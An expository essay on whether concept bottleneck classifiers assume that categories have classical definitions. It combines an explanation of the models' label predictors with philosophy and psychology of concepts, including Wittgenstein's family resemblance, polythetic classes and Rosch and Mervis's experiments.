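# Do concept bottleneck models assume that categories have definitions?

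## Definitions, attributes and the concept bottleneck model

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning classifier that works in two steps. It first scores an input on a list of attributes that people have named, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak". It then computes a class, such as a bird species, from those scores alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on bird photographs and knee x-rays. They wanted a model that its users could question and correct. An ordinary neural network gives a radiologist little beyond its prediction. With a bottleneck model, she can also check whether the network scored a bone spur as present, change that score, and see whether the prediction changes.

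Researchers were using human-chosen attributes to recognise faces and animals in 2009, before the name "concept bottleneck model" existed. End-to-end networks, which go straight from pixels to an answer, soon became more accurate than those early systems, which also needed people to annotate every image. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), a paper on arranging attributes in hierarchies, models trained on paired images and text have since removed that need. The field has grown quickly. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 papers on bottleneck models, over 80% of them about images only.

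A list of features that settles what a thing is looks a lot like a definition. The view that our categories rest on definitions is called the classical theory of concepts. It went largely unchallenged until the 1950s, when Wittgenstein argued that "game" has no definition, and psychologists turned against it in the 1970s. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, psychologists and cognitive scientists now reject it almost universally, though some philosophers defend qualified versions. So if bottleneck models work only for categories that have definitions, they suit rather few of the categories people use.

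### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition for belonging to a category is one that every member must meet. Being unmarried, being male and being an adult are each necessary for being a bachelor. None of these is sufficient alone, since a ten-year-old boy is unmarried and male but is not a bachelor. Together they are sufficient, because anyone who meets all three is a bachelor. Here, a definition is a set of features that are each necessary and together sufficient.

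"Triangle" is a clearer case. A triangle is a closed plane figure with three straight sides. Without the word "closed", the definition would be too broad because it would include an open zigzag of three lines. Requiring equal sides would make it too narrow because it would exclude most triangles.

Philosophers test a proposed definition by looking for such counterexamples among possible cases as well as actual ones. Even if every bachelor alive owned a telephone, owning one would not be part of being a bachelor. This standard is demanding for anything learned from examples, because a rule that sorts every photograph in a dataset correctly has been tested only on actual cases. The rule may rely on a feature that the pictured birds of a species happen to share but that is not part of being that species.

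Some classical theorists ask for more still. They want a definition to settle every possible case and to contain no vague terms.

### What the classical theory was for

In *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) state the theory as the claim that most concepts, especially those expressed by single words, encode necessary and sufficient conditions for their own application. The theory lasted so long because a single structure seemed to serve four functions.

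The theory that concepts have definitions explained both categorisation and learning. On this view, you judge whether something is a chair by checking that it has every required feature, such as a seat, a back and legs. Learning is the same process in reverse, with a child acquiring a concept by putting its features together. The psychologist Eve Clark proposed in 1973 that children first take "brother" to mean something like "male, not adult", then drop the age restriction and add "sibling", and later add that the relation runs both ways.

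The third job of definitions was analysis. We can infer "Smith is a man" from "Smith is a bachelor" without surveying bachelors, but inferring it from "Smith is a weight-lifter" is a guess about weight-lifters. This difference makes sense if the concept BACHELOR contains MAN as a part (concept names are usually written in capitals). The same idea supports the old philosophical practice of asking what knowledge or justice is and expecting a definition as the answer.

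Finally, the classical theory explains reference, or which things a concept applies to. A concept applies to whatever satisfies its definition, so a person can apply it wrongly. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, attribute much of the theory's appeal to its use of the same components to explain learning, sorting and reference.

The definition of "bachelor" includes "adult" and "male", which may have definitions of their own, but the theory eventually needs primitives, features that have no definition. Empiricists such as Locke took the primitives to be sensory. His idea of gold included yellowness, great weight and solubility in *aqua regia*, a mixture of acids. Attributes like "black wing" have a similar role in a concept bottleneck model, since the classification is based on them and people identify them by looking.

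Panu Raatikainen's *Classical Theory of Concepts*, in the Encyclopedia of the Mind, distinguishes two claims that go by the theory's name. The metaphysical claim is that the category has a definition. The psychological claim is that anyone who has the concept knows the definition and, in the version relevant to experiments, uses it to sort things. The metaphysical claim can be true when the psychological one is false. Triangles, for example, have a definition that schoolchildren can recite, but *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that educated adults often deny that scalene triangles, which have three unequal sides, are triangles. Some also classed 798 as odd. People made these errors even without time pressure, and even when they could state the conditions in full.

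People can have a concept without using its definition, or even knowing it. They talked about water long before anyone knew its chemistry. If being H2O is what makes something water, speakers had the concept for millennia without knowing its definition.

Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, concludes that psychologists and philosophers have been asking different questions. Psychologists want to know how people categorise, while philosophers want to know what a concept refers to and why. The early hope was that a definition would answer both questions. An experiment in which people sort birds by resemblance doesn't settle whether "bird" has a definition, and a zoologist's definition of "bird" doesn't settle how people recognise one. The rule a trained classifier learns might match the category's definition, the way people sort, or neither.

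The classifier can still usefully be compared with a definition, which Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, describes as a function that takes a set of properties and returns a decision. In Hampton's example, from jury service in London, the jury could convict someone of receiving stolen goods only if it was sure that the accused possessed the goods, that the goods were stolen, and that the accused knew it. People seem to learn easily rules that join properties with "and", as this one does. When Bruner, Goodnow and Austin had students work out hidden rules over 81 figures in the 1950s, such rules tended to be the easiest to find.

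The second half of a bottleneck model is also a function from properties to a decision, but that alone does not make it a definition. The rule "at least two of these three" takes the same inputs as the jury's rule, but it makes no single property necessary.

### Two meanings of "concept"

The word "concept" can cause confusion here because psychologists and machine-learning researchers use it differently. For psychologists and many philosophers, a concept is a mental representation of a whole category, so you use your concept CROW to think about crows. In the machine-learning papers, a "concept" is one item on the bottleneck's list. Koh and colleagues use 112 "concepts" for birds, but none of them is the concept of a crow, and a psychologist would call them features.

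| Example | Psychology and philosophy | Bottleneck papers |
|---|---|---|
| "black wing" | feature | concept, attribute |
| crows, as a group | category | class, label |
| a person's idea of crows | concept | no standard term |

The older computer-vision word "attribute" avoids the clash and leaves "concept" free for its psychological sense. It also helps to distinguish "class" from "category", since a class is a category that someone has picked as a prediction target.

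### How the model works

Write x for the input, here a photograph stored as a long list of numbers, c for its attributes and y for its class. The model has two parts. The concept predictor g maps the photograph to one score per attribute, and the label predictor f maps those scores to a class. The prediction, ŷ, is

ŷ = f(g(x))

This is a bottleneck because f never receives x, so anything in the photograph that does not affect the attribute scores cannot affect the answer.

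For birds, Koh and colleagues used a public dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each species has one list of 112 yes-or-no attributes, which they obtained by majority vote over noisy annotations. Their g is Inception-v3, an image-recognition network that they adapted to the task. Their f is a single linear layer, about the simplest predictor available. For each species, it computes a weighted sum of the attribute scores plus a constant, and it predicts the species with the highest total. With 112 attributes and 200 species, it has 22,400 weights. Knab and colleagues found that linear label predictors are still by far the most popular, and most models use continuous attribute scores.

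Training means choosing f and g so that errors on labelled examples are small. Let L_C measure how far the predicted attributes are from the labelled ones, added up over all attributes, and L_Y how far the predicted species is from the labelled one. Σ adds up over the training photographs. Koh and colleagues compared three procedures, with these results on new photographs:

| Training | Loss to minimise | Species error | Attribute error |
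|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | for g: Σ L_C(g(x), c); for f: Σ L_Y(f(c), y) | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | for g: the same; then, with g fixed, for f: Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y) | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | for f and g at once: Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)] | 19.9% | 3.1% |

An ordinary network trained without attributes got the species wrong 17.5% of the time, so the bottleneck reduces accuracy somewhat here, and joint training recovers most of the loss.

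The procedures differ in what f learns from. In independent training, f learns from the attribute labels themselves, which for birds are zeros and ones. In sequential training, it learns from the scores that g produces, including the mistakes, and can adapt to them. In joint training, g can adapt as well. The number λ sets how much attribute errors count relative to species errors. As λ approaches zero, the attributes stop mattering and the model becomes an ordinary network, while as λ grows very large, the result approaches sequential training. For birds, λ was set to 0.01, which leaves g a fair amount of freedom to adjust its attribute scores in ways that help predict the species.

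That freedom can cause leakage, where attribute scores carry information about the class beyond what the named attributes express. A set of attributes is complete if it contains everything about the input that bears on the class. Knab and colleagues write the assumption of completeness as y ⊥ x | c, meaning that once you know the attributes, the photograph gives no further information about the species. They also link incompleteness to leakage, since a model with an incomplete list may encode the missing information in the scores it does have.

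### One photograph, from pixels to species

Suppose someone takes a photo of a crow in warm evening light, and its wings look brownish in the photo. The numbers that follow are invented, but the sequential and joint bird models use the same steps.

The concept predictor turns the pixels into 112 raw scores, which can be positive or negative. "Black wing" gets −1.4 and "brown wing" gets 1.2. The logistic function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), converts a raw score s into a probability, so the model gives black wings a probability of about 0.20 and brown wings about 0.77. The label predictor uses the raw scores. Suppose its weights for "crow" are 2 on black wing and −1 on brown wing, and its weights for "brown thrasher" are −1 and 2. Suppose also that everything else about the bird adds 6 to the crow's total and 3 to the thrasher's.

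- Crow: 6 + 2 × (−1.4) − 1 × 1.2 = 2.0
- Brown thrasher: 3 − 1 × (−1.4) + 2 × 1.2 = 6.8

If no other species does better, the model answers "brown thrasher".

Now a birder looks at the picture and objects that the wing is black. An intervention replaces a predicted attribute score with a person's judgment and recomputes the class. Because f expects raw scores rather than a yes or no, Koh and colleagues substitute the 95th percentile of that attribute's scores in the training data for a yes and the 5th percentile for a no, which are extreme but realistic values. They also change related attributes together, since naming the wing colour answers the question for every colour. If the substituted values are 3 for black and −4 for brown, and the other wing colours already had low scores that barely move, the crow's total rises to 6 + 6 + 4 = 16 and the thrasher's falls to 3 − 3 − 8 = −8. The model's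 prediction is now "crow", although the photograph and the weights have not changed.

In the experiments, a program rather than a birder made the corrections. It looked up the correct attribute values in the dataset and supplied them for the visible parts of the bird. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of attributes had been corrected. Independently trained models responded best to correction, which makes sense because their f had learned from the same kind of labels. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the set-up assumes that experts never misjudge an attribute and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

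They also stress that an intervention changes a number inside the model and nothing in the world. An attribute can therefore be useful without being part of what makes the bird a crow, as long as it goes along with being a crow reliably enough for f to use it. A good classifier may get by on evidence that something belongs to a category, without using the conditions for membership that a definition lists.

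### Where a definition could come in

There are four places in this machinery where someone could have assumed a definition, perhaps without noticing:

- The rule f. If a species won only when every attribute on its list was present, f would have the form of the jury's rule, with each attribute necessary and the whole list sufficient.
- The claim that the attributes suffice. Since f sees nothing else, the design relies on the list to contain whatever separates one species from another.
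- The class-level label table. Giving "black wing" to every crow in the training data treats the attribute as something no crow lacks, whatever the individual photographs show.
- The binary attribute. A yes-or-no label requires each wing to count as black or not black, so even if "crow" needs no sharp boundary, "black wing" seems to.

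## Why many categories resist definition

Whether a bottleneck model assumes definitions matters because most categories appear to lack them. Philosophers have looked for definitions since Plato and have agreed on very few, which Laurence and Margolis call Plato's problem. One of their examples is "knowledge", which many philosophers took to mean justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963. In a later case of the same type, Henry turns on the television on the day of the Wimbledon final, watches John McEnroe win and concludes that McEnroe is this year's champion. But the cameras have broken down, and Henry is watching a recording of last year's final. Meanwhile, McEnroe is winning this year's final too. Henry has a true belief and good reasons for it, but few people would say that he knows McEnroe is this year's champion. Since 1963, philosophers have proposed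 many extra conditions for knowledge, but none has won general agreement.

Ordinary words are also hard to define. The philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to define the verb "paint", even using the noun "paint" in the definition. Covering something with paint isn't enough, since an exploding paint factory may cover bystanders without painting them. Adding that a person must do the covering doesn't help, since you don't paint your shoes by kicking over a bucket and drenching them. Fodor's view was that doing it on purpose isn't enough either. Michelangelo deliberately covered the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel with paint, but according to Fodor he was painting a picture on the ceiling, which is different from painting the ceiling.

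Wittgenstein described how a category could be coherent without a definition, which makes it more plausible that many categories have none. On its own, the long run of failed attempts to define categories might only mean that definitions are hard to find.

### Wittgenstein on games

In section 65 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a critic who objects that he has discussed all sorts of uses of language without ever saying what makes them all language. Wittgenstein admits this. He replies that these activities have no one thing in common that makes us use the same word for all of them, and that we call them all "language" because they resemble one another in many different ways. He uses games to explain what he means.

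In section 66 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein warns against reasoning that board games, card games and ball games must share something because we call them all games. He advises "don't think, but look!" and then checks several features that games might share. Patience has only one player, so it involves no competition between players. A child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Skill and luck play different parts in different games, and skill at chess differs from skill at tennis. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has few of the other features. As we move from one group of games to the next, some similarities disappear and others appear.

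In section 67, Wittgenstein calls this pattern "family resemblance". Members of a family may resemble one another in build, eye colour, gait or temperament, and these resemblances overlap without any one of them being shared by the whole family. He thinks the kinds of number form a family in the same way. We may call something new a number because it is directly related to several things we already call numbers. He compares this to spinning a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres and doesn't require any single fibre to run its whole length.

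Fortis, in *Family resemblance and semantics*, points to the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart as one forerunner of the idea. In 1816 Stewart attacked the assumption that everything we call by one name must share an essential idea. He analysed "beautiful" as a chain of meanings, each generalised from the one before.

Wittgenstein's survey doesn't establish that "game" has no definition, because it rules out only a handful of possible common features. His case against amusement is also weak. He asks whether all games are amusing and tells us to compare chess with noughts and crosses, but one could reply that both amuse the people who choose to play them. The survey does succeed against the claim that games must have something in common because they are all called "games". People use the word easily without being able to name a common feature, so their success with it is no evidence that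 they rely on one.

### Features joined by "or"

Wittgenstein anticipates the reply that all games do have something in common. If we listed every feature that links some games to others and joined these features with "or", every game would satisfy the resulting condition.

A category can have a necessary and sufficient condition even if its members have no feature in common. *Family Resemblances* (Rosch and Mervis, 1975) represents Wittgenstein's idea with four items, AB, BC, CD and DE, where each letter is a feature. No feature occurs in all four, and AB and DE share nothing. Yet all four satisfy the condition "has A and B, or B and C, or C and D, or D and E". If nothing else satisfies it, the condition is necessary and sufficient for belonging to the group. Anyone can write a condition like this for any finite collection whose members differ from everything else, even an arbitrary collection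 such as the contents of a drawer.

Wittgenstein answers that this is "only playing with words". One might as well say that something runs through the whole thread, namely the continuous overlapping of the fibres. The long condition is true, but you can write it only after you have decided what belongs, so it can't explain that decision or help with a new candidate such as EF. In section 68 the critic tries again, proposing that "number" means "cardinal number or rational number or real number" and so on. Wittgenstein replies that we can use "number" with fixed limits like these, but we can also leave it open to new cases, which is how we use "game".

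In a concept bottleneck model, a flexible enough label predictor can reproduce any consistent table of training examples. A formula that labels every training photograph correctly may therefore be no more of a definition than a list of a drawer's contents.

### Polythetic classes

"Overlapping similarities" is vague, and the philosopher of biology Morton Beckner made the idea more precise in *The Biological Way of Thought* (1959). Take a group of things K and a list of properties G. K is a polythetic class relative to G if:

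1. each member of K has a large number of the properties in G;
2. each property in G belongs to a large number of the members of K;
3. no property in G belongs to every member of K.

Beckner used the word "polytypic", but biologists later settled on "polythetic". They call a class "monothetic" if it has a definition in the classical sense.

The four items ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD form a polythetic class. Each item has three of the four features, each feature occurs in three of the four items, and no feature occurs in all of them. Any two items share two features, so they resemble one another more closely than the items in the chain from AB to DE. In general, if each member has at least m of n properties, any two members share at least 2m − n of them, which is two when m is three and n is four. Each item in the chain has only two of five features, so 2m − n is negative and two items may have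 no features in common.

Beckner didn't specify how many properties count as "a large number". His conditions describe the members of a group but don't yet determine whether a new case belongs. We could decide that by requiring a minimum number of properties, which would give an m-of-n rule.

Whether a class is polythetic depends on the list of features, G, so a class can be polythetic relative to one list and have a definition relative to another. If triangles are described only by their colour, size and orientation, there is no feature that they all share. If "has three straight sides" and "is closed" are added to the list, triangles have a definition. So finding no common feature on one list doesn't show that a category has no definition at all. To show that, you would have to show that no list of features would give it one.

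### What people list for furniture and fruit

Rosch and Mervis followed Wittgenstein's advice to look by asking 400 psychology students to describe everyday items. They picked 20 items from each of six common categories (furniture, vehicle, fruit, weapon, vegetable and clothing), ranging from very typical examples to very poor ones. Each student received one item from every category and had a minute and a half to list the attributes of each, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false. When students had listed an attribute for one item that was plainly true of another, the judges credited it to both.

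In four of the categories, only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two, none did. Three of the four shared attributes also applied to many things outside the category, so they can't distinguish members from non-members. For fruit, the shared attribute was "you eat it", which is also true of bread. Most attributes that applied to more than one item in a category did not apply to all of them, as Wittgenstein would have expected.

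Rosch and Mervis also measured how much each item overlapped with the rest of its category. For each attribute, they counted how many of the category's 20 items had it. An item's score was the sum of the counts for its attributes. To take an invented example, if 11 pieces of furniture have legs and 5 are for sitting on, an item with just those two attributes scores 16. They compared these scores with typicality ratings from an earlier study, in which people judged how well each item fitted their idea of the category. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

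| Category | Correlation between overlap and typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical items |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 |
| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 |

The five least typical items in a category shared at most two attributes. Rosch and Mervis think the contrast with typical items explains why definitions seem so natural. Students and audiences kept telling them that the members of a category surely had many attributes in common, even when they couldn't name one without exceptions. When people think of furniture, they probably picture chairs and tables, which do have a lot in common.

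A defender of definitions has two good replies. One is that the list of items begs the question. The 20 pieces of furniture include a telephone, the vehicles include an elevator, and the weapons include words and a foot. If a telephone isn't furniture, it doesn't matter that it lacks what chairs and wardrobes share. The other reply is that students given 90 seconds write down what comes to mind, and may leave out features that are too obvious or too abstract to mention. The judges weren't allowed to add any. Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher can always invent attributes that define a category, but they claim that people don't seem to have such attributes in mind.

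They also found that when students described pictures from narrower categories, such as chairs, cars and lamps, many more attributes applied to every member. Even narrower categories, such as kitchen chairs, share most of their attributes with similar categories, such as living-room chairs. This suggests that for a class as narrow as a bird species, attributes that nearly all members have may be easier to find than a combination that only they have.

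### A category with no common feature

Whatever one thinks about furniture, Rosch and Mervis proved that people can learn a category whose members share no feature, because they built some. One consisted of these six strings:

JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF, QBLFS

No letter occurs in all six, and the two end strings have no letter in common. Students had to tell strings like these, with the letters within each string scrambled, from strings in a second category. They practised until they had gone through the whole set twice without a mistake. They made an average of 2.8 errors on the two middle strings, which overlap most with the others, and 5.5 on the two end strings. After practice, they also recognised the middle strings faster, in 560 milliseconds compared with 692 for the end strings.

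The task was easier than it looks because the second category used entirely different letters. A student who remembered that Q belonged to the first category could be sure of any string that contained it, so each letter was sufficient for membership even though none was necessary. In a further experiment, the two categories had some letters in common. Rosch and Mervis had to leave out the type of category whose most central strings shared letters with the other category, because students couldn't learn it in the hour available. People can therefore learn categories whose members have no common feature, but their success depends heavily on how different the alternatives are.

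### Typicality and odd numbers

Many psychologists took the typicality findings as evidence against definitions. They reasoned that if a definition determined membership, every member would belong equally, and nobody would call an apple a better fruit than an olive.

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, tested this reasoning on categories that have definitions if any do. They repeated an earlier experiment of Rosch's with sports, vehicles, fruits and vegetables, and added odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometry figures. People gave graded ratings to all of them, and rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. In a second experiment, participants were quicker to confirm that good examples belonged to a category, for both types of category. They then asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of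 degree. These participants judged that "odd number" was well defined, but still gave its members graded ratings.

Graded typicality is therefore compatible with having a definition. Hampton, whose research supports the prototype view (that we sort things by their similarity to a typical case), accepts this and notes that some cases of a given crime can be more typical than others. The correlations in the table above are still good evidence about what makes an item seem typical, but they are little evidence against definitions. The argument against definitions has to rest on the simpler finding that people listed hardly any attributes that all members share.

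To explain their results, Armstrong and colleagues sketch a dual theory, in which a concept comes with a separate procedure for identifying its members. You may know that a grandmother is the mother of a parent and still pick one out in a crowd by her grey hair. This would explain why 3 seems a better odd number than 447 to people who know that both are odd. Armstrong and colleagues do not offer this as a defence of the classical theory, and they go on to argue that lists of features, whether defining or merely typical, are too limited to describe mental categories in general.

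### Hidden features and the definition of a game

Maurice Mandelbaum used Wittgenstein's own metaphor against him in a 1965 essay, *Family Resemblances and Generalization Concerning the Arts*. Two strangers may look alike, but we don't call this a family resemblance unless they are related. People belong to the same family because they are related by ancestry, which you can't see in their faces. Games might likewise have something in common that you can't see by watching them, such as the purpose for which people play. Someone telling fortunes with cards can look just like someone playing patience, but they are trying to do different things.

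The philosopher Colin McGinn makes the same distinction in *Against Family Resemblance*. Resemblance isn't necessary for belonging to a family, since some people look like nobody else in theirs, and it isn't sufficient, since some outsiders look just like the family's members. Common descent seems to be both necessary and sufficient. In Beckner's terms, a family is at best polythetic when the list of features covers only noses, eyes and gaits, but it may have a definition once the list includes parentage.

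People let hidden features overrule appearances, at least for living things. Hampton found that they consider a whale quite typical of fish but are less willing to count it as one. Seahorses showed the opposite pattern, with people more willing to count them as fish than to consider them typical. He suggests that people defer to biologists about what belongs in a category but judge what is typical by similarity. This is a weakness in Wittgenstein's method, since looking reveals only visible features. Any list of attributes chosen because a camera can detect them may have the same weakness.

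Bernard Suits offered a definition of a game in *The Grasshopper* (1978). As McGinn summarises it, a game is any activity with rules in which players freely take a less efficient route to their goal than they could. It would be quicker for a golfer to carry the ball to the hole, or for a patience player to sort the cards by hand, but the rules forbid it. The definition also fits chess, tennis and poker, although they look nothing alike, because it concerns how the players' goals relate to the rules.

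Suits's definition fits some of Wittgenstein's examples less well. A child throwing a ball at a wall has no goal, and nobody playing ring-a-ring-a-roses is choosing a less efficient way to reach one. Suits's defenders can answer that the first is mere play and the second a kind of dance, and that we call them games only loosely. Wittgenstein would not have accepted this. In section 76 he writes that if someone drew a sharp boundary around "game", he couldn't acknowledge it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he hadn't wanted to draw one at all. The new concept would be similar to his but not the same.

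The disagreement is about whether a good theory may correct ordinary usage in borderline cases. We let biologists do this when they told us that whales are not fish. It is less clear that anyone has the authority to do it for games. Suits has at least shown that Wittgenstein gave up too early, since a single definition covers far more games than you would expect from section 66 of the *Philosophical Investigations*.

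McGinn considers Suits's definition a refutation of Wittgenstein, but he also suggests that, even if that definition fails, all games may have in common just that they are games, and the concept can't be broken down further. We don't conclude that "colour" is a family resemblance concept just because red and blue have no particular shade in common. This is a fair objection to Wittgenstein, who moves quickly from the failure of definitions to overlapping similarities. But it doesn't support the classical theory, because if "game" is unanalysable, no list of simpler features can define it.

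### How much resemblance is enough?

McGinn's other main objection is that resemblance is too easy to find, since everything resembles everything else in some respect. Suppose one car has the same colour as a second, which is the same model as a third. The first and third may share neither colour nor model. If chains of resemblance like this were enough for membership, they would soon connect games with everything else. Hitting stones with a stick to clear a patch of ground is a lot like golf, but it isn't a game. Suits had asked why we don't call a police officer's pursuit of a robber a game if resemblance is what counts.

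A chain of similarities does not meet McGinn's objection. A polythetic class is less exposed to it, because members must have many properties from one fixed list, so a single similarity counts for little. Rosch and Mervis add a second restriction, that good members should have little in common with neighbouring categories. They tested this with pictures of chairs and cars. The more typical a chair was, the fewer attributes it shared with sofas, stools and cushions (a correlation of −0.67), and the correlation was stronger for cars compared with trucks, buses and motorcycles (−0.86). According to Fortis, the linguists who later adopted their theory tended to neglect this contrast between categories and kept mainly the central cases and the chains, the version most exposed to McGinn's objection.

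The same problem arises when people try to code the idea. Amanpour and Ghojogh (2026), in *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm*, link each data point to those of its nearest neighbours that resemble it strongly enough, and treat everything connected by a chain of links as one family. The result depends on the threshold for "strongly enough". On a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.90 split their test data into many groups, 0.70 gave six, and 0.60 gave the correct two. They can automate the choice, but only by adding a rule that favours well-separated groups that are not too small. Resemblance alone doesn't determine where one family stops and the next begins, so a person or a procedure has to decide which features count and how many are enough.

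### What is proved and what is only likely

The critique shows that a useful category doesn't need a feature that all its members share. Polythetic classes are coherent, and students in the letter-string experiment learned to sort one without error. So a class needn't have a definition just because people, or a trained model, can recognise its members.

A particular category, such as furniture or games, probably has no definition, but nobody can check every possible list of features, and a good candidate may turn up late, as Suits's did. Still, evidence against definitions has accumulated. For his doctoral research, Hampton interviewed people in depth about eight category terms. Only half had features that could serve as a necessary rule, and people couldn't identify those features. In *Natural categories* (1978), McCloskey and Glucksberg report that students disagreed with one another, and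 often with their own earlier answers, about cases such as whether bookends are furniture.

People also reason in ways that would make little sense if they were applying definitions. They agree that a child's car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but they usually don't accept that a car seat is furniture. When Hampton asked whether a lift is a vehicle, 54% said yes. In another group, 82% agreed that it is a machine that is also a vehicle, although nothing can be both without being a vehicle. Hampton suggests that people check whether enough features match, and that they consider different features each time. A classical theorist could reply that people are bad at applying definitions they have, as they are with scalene triangles. The theorist could then still claim that the categories have definitions, but not that people sort by them.

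Bird species, the classes in Koh and colleagues' experiments, are a harder case than furniture because biologists have studied them so closely. Amanpour and Ghojogh summarise a common view in the philosophy of biology that no single genetic, anatomical or ecological trait belongs to all members of a species and to nothing else. On this view, members also differ in which typical traits they have, which makes it much harder to define a species by combining several traits that every member has. Some species form a ring of populations in which neighbours interbreed but the populations at the two ends do not, even where they meet, much like the chain from AB to DE.

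Mandelbaum's reply could apply here too. Perhaps a bird is a crow because of its ancestry, or because of which other birds it can breed with. But neither is on a list of wing colours and beak shapes, and a bird can be a crow even if it hatches with white feathers.

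## How the label predictor turns attributes into a class

The most obvious place for a definition in a bottleneck model is the label predictor f. In most models f is a weighted sum. Depending on its weights and cut-off, it can express a definition, a family resemblance or a mixture of the two.

### Six attributes and a cut-off

A label predictor could give each of six yes-or-no attributes, A to F, a weight of 1, so that the sum counts how many are present. It would then assign the class to anything whose sum is above a cut-off. Six attributes can occur in 2⁶ = 64 different patterns.

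| Cut-off | Rule | Patterns accepted | Attributes any two accepted patterns must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | all six | 1 | 6 |
| 4.5 | at least five | 7 | 4 |
| 3.5 | at least four | 22 | 2 |
| 2.5 | at least three | 42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | at least one | 63 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 5.5, the sum works as a definition. Only a bird with all six attributes scores above it, so each attribute is necessary and the six together are sufficient.

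With a cut-off of 2.5, no attribute is necessary, because a bird that lacks A can still have three of the other five. A bird with only A, B and C qualifies, and so does a bird with only D, E and F, although they share none of the six attributes. The 42 accepted patterns also meet Beckner's conditions for a polythetic class. Each pattern has at least half of the attributes, and each attribute occurs in 26 of the 42 patterns, so none occurs in all of them. Beckner did not specify the minimum number of attributes a member must have, which here is three of six. This is an m-of-n rule, with m = 3 and n = 6, and doctors use rules of the same form in some diagnostic checklists.

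Unequal weights can combine a necessary attribute with an m-of-n rule. Suppose A has a weight of 4, B to F each have a weight of 1, and the cut-off is 5.5. A is necessary because the other five add up to only 5, but it isn't sufficient, since it also needs any two of them. In general, when all the weights are positive, an attribute is necessary if the others together can't exceed the cut-off, and sufficient if its own weight does. The usual linear layer therefore doesn't presuppose a definition, and finding out whether a trained one makes any attribute necessary requires comparing its weights with the cut-off.

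The arithmetic is this simple only for hard scores, which f learns from in independent training. Raw scores have no upper limit, so an extreme score on one attribute can make up for the absence of almost any other. The scores also may not track the attributes they are named after. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that many recent models compute the attribute scores with a linear layer too. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the model can behave as if the attributes weren't there, in which case you can't learn anything from its weights about what makes something a crow. On photographs from 100 classes, such models were more than 85% accurate even when the "attributes" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

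### Winning against rival classes

The bird models assign each bird to the species with the highest of 200 totals, so there is no fixed cut-off. A bird scores higher as a crow than as a brown thrasher when the crow total minus the thrasher total is above zero, and this difference between two weighted sums is also a weighted sum. The model therefore classifies a bird as a crow only if it passes 199 such tests, one against each other species, and each test has its own weights.

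The label predictor chooses the class with the highest total, so how many of the crow's attributes a bird needs to be classed as a crow depends on how well it fits the other classes. Suppose that A, B and C each add 1 to the crow's total, and D, E and F each add 1 to the thrasher's. The predictor labels a bird with only A a crow, by 1 to 0. It labels a bird with A, B, D, E and F a thrasher, by 3 to 2, even though this bird has more of the crow's attributes than the first.

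The totals also have no absolute meaning, since adding 10 to every species' total would change no prediction. Baugh, Cingillioglu and Russo (2023), in *Neuro-symbolic Rule Learning in Real-world Classification Tasks*, give an example with three classes whose totals are −2, 1.5 and 3. The usual training procedure converts these into probabilities of 0.006, 0.181 and 0.813, which clearly favor the third class. But if a total above zero meant that the input belonged to that class, this input would belong to two classes.

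They then trained a small network to predict all 200 bird species from their attributes. It picked the right species every time, which is easier than it sounds because every bird of a species had the same list of attributes. When they counted every species with a total above zero as a "yes", its score fell to 0.010, on a scale where naming only the correct species scores 1 and naming it along with 99 wrong ones scores 0.01.

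In a highest-score model, the condition for counting as a crow depends on which other birds are in the dataset, whereas a definition of "crow" shouldn't. If you add ravens to the list of classes, some patterns that used to count as crows will count as ravens, though nothing about crows has changed. Rosch and Mervis thought that contrast with neighbouring categories was part of what makes something a good member of its own category, so in this respect the model is closer to their account than to the classical theory. But the model decides membership only by comparing scores. It will classify a photograph of a teapot as some species of bird, because one of the 200 totals has to be the highest.

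### A species with two plumages

A weighted sum with a cut-off can't represent some categories. Suppose that in one species the males have a black head (A) and an orange breast (B), while the females have a brown head (C) and a streaked breast (D). In a second species, black heads go with streaked breasts and brown heads with orange ones. To pick out the first species, the sum would have to accept "(A and B) or (C and D)" and reject "(A and D) or (B and C)", which no choice of weights and cut-off can do.

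No such sum exists. Call the weights w_A, w_B, w_C and w_D, and the cut-off t.

- To accept the males and females of the first species, we need w_A + w_B > t and w_C + w_D > t. Adding these, the four weights come to more than 2t.
- To reject the crossed pairs, we need w_A + w_D ≤ t and w_B + w_C ≤ t. Adding these, the same four weights come to at most 2t.

They can't both be true. A weighted sum counts each attribute separately, so it can't count a black head only when it comes with an orange breast. These two species are not linearly separable, meaning that no weighted sum with a cut-off tells them apart perfectly.

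With more classes, a linear layer can get round this problem. Suppose the crossed pairs belong to two other species, one with black heads and streaked breasts and the other with brown heads and orange breasts. Each of these species gets one point for each of its two attributes that a bird has, while our species gets a fixed score of 1.5. The other species then score 2 on their own birds and 1 on ours, so our species has the highest score only on its own birds. The classifier is correct, but no attribute counts towards our species' score, so its weights are far from a definition.

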